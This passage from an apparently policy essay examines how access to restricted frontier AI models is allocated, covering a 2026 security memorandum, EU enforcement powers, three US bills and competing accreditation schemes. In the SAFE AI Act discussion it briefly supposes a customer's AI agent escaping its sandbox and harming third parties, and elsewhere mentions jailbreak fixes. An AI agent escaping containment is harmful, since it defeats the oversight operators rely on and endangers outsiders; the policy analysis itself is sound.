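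The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI was testing OpenAI's Astra models by December, so any restriction on such sharing cannot be complete.

### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence. To get the strongest models to national security staff "without delay", it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.

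The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, weaken or significantly change an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

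These terms are far stronger than any an ordinary customer gets. Anthropic can remove a private company for misuse, but it could need an intelligence agency's consent to remove that agency if their contract followed the memorandum's terms. The ban on unapproved changes might also cover new safeguards, so if Anthropic found a jailbreak, it might have to wait for approval before blocking it on the agency's systems.

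The government has an understandable reason for this, since a military unit should not lose its software in the middle of an operation. But removing access is also the main penalty a company can impose for misuse. For these customers, the memorandum instead makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law on surveillance and civil liberties. It also calls for a classified annex, so the public can see less of how these customers use the models than of how the companies treat everyone else.

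The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, and it does not help water companies or software makers get access. In it, the government promised its own staff a dependable supply of AI. A week later, the Commerce Department interrupted the supply to everyone else.

### What European law and the American bills would change

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or order the company to take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

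These powers can keep a model out of Europe but cannot make one available there. A German hospital group that Anthropic has rejected cannot use the Act to demand access, and the Commission cannot overrule an American export order. The Act could still help indirectly, because if the Commission asked a company how it vets the users of a dangerous model, it would have to explain its process to an outsider.

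*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before the US Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it would work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
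| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations do the testing | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations test models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Revised version, without its earlier Republican co-leader |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and models must meet government standards | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

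All three deal with model safety, and none seems to set rules for choosing between applicants. The MONITOR Act would come closest to the arrangement that developed in June, but with a basis in law. Its effect on defenders would depend partly on whether giving a model to fifty vetted partners counts as a release. If it does, the partners must wait for approval like everyone else. Otherwise, a company could still start with a group it chose itself.

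The SAFE AI Act would require models to be checked before a company uses them, even internally, so gating a release would not avoid the check. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. A company that might have to pay for damage done by a customer's escaped agent would have good reason to inspect that customer's sandbox, and perhaps to turn away small applicants whose security it could not easily check.

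None of this will happen soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in March 2027, those parts would not begin until September 2028, probably several generations of models from now. The Commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately once the Act became law.

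Anthropic has asked for legislation. Two days before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, so its complaint about the order was mainly about the process. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for a law in similar terms, adding that the next president can easily undo anything this one arranges by order.

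### Three ways to allocate access

Companies could keep choosing their users, the government could license those users, or an independent body could accredit organisations, with every maker accepting its accreditation. The third system does not exist yet for restricted models, but parts of it do. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST, a membership body for security testing firms, as evidence for Red Team Access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre approves firms to test government systems under a scheme called CHECK.

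| | Company discretion | Government licensing | Independent accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for the lowest tier, weeks or more for higher ones | About two weeks for over 100 organisations in June, under great pressure | Slow the first time, then quick with every maker |
| Fairness | Published criteria in places, but no outside appeal | A law could require reasons and appeals. The June list came with neither | Common standards and appeals, but fees weigh on small firms |
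| Risk of abuse | Favouring partners and the company's own products | Punishing a company or country for political reasons | Established firms keeping newcomers out |
| Foreign organisations | Depends on the company, within US law | Likely to wait longest | Easiest to recognise across borders, though US law still applies |
| Unpublished flaws | The maker may see what its customers find | Intelligence agencies may learn of them | The accrediting body need not see any |

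A twelve-person testing firm in Portugal that also sells a code scanner, for example, would today have to apply separately to Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell competing products. If the US government licensed access, the firm would depend on American officials who have little reason to prioritise it. An accrediting body would check whether the firm's staff are competent, its systems secure and its past work lawful. The firm could use the result with both companies, and could challenge a refusal without having to argue with a competitor.

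Accreditation has weaknesses too. A certificate describes an organisation on the day of inspection, and somebody may take over its account the following week, so makers would still need to monitor usage and be able to suspend an account within minutes. The accrediting body would also need funding, and if that came from the firms it inspects or from the AI companies, the same conflicts of interest could return. Setting it up might take a year or more, which is longer than the first head start lasted.

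The government can judge some threats better than the others can, because it has intelligence about foreign attackers that no company can see, but it is also the most dangerous place to put the whole decision. When Commerce suspended Anthropic's models, the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated. Rozenshtein noted reports that the administration had no plans to apply similar controls to other companies' models with comparable abilities. None of this proves that officials acted out of spite, but published criteria would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, adds that the government has no standard way to evaluate these risks and few remedies milder than a shutdown. One milder remedy would have been to ask Anthropic to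 block one type of request for a week.

Knowledge of unpublished flaws may be the most valuable thing any of these bodies controls. In November, Anthropic alone knew of about 28,000 possible flaws in open-source software that nobody had reviewed or reported. The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse, which Anthropic has agreed to take part in, could spare maintainers many duplicate reports.

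But the order also gives a consulting role in the clearinghouse to the NSA, which breaks into foreign systems as part of its work. The United States has a separate process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence purposes, and the order does not explicitly exempt flaws sent to the clearinghouse from that process. A foreign software maker, or an American one with foreign customers, might reasonably want a promise that every flaw it submits will go by a fixed date to the people who can fix it.

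An independent body should probably decide which organisations qualify, while makers keep the power to suspend an account at once and governments can block a named model or user for stated reasons. Whoever suspends access should have to explain the decision within a few days to a reviewer with no stake in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI could start this kind of review now, but they would need to appoint an outside reviewer for refusals and removals, keep their product teams away from competitors' applications, and publish the results.
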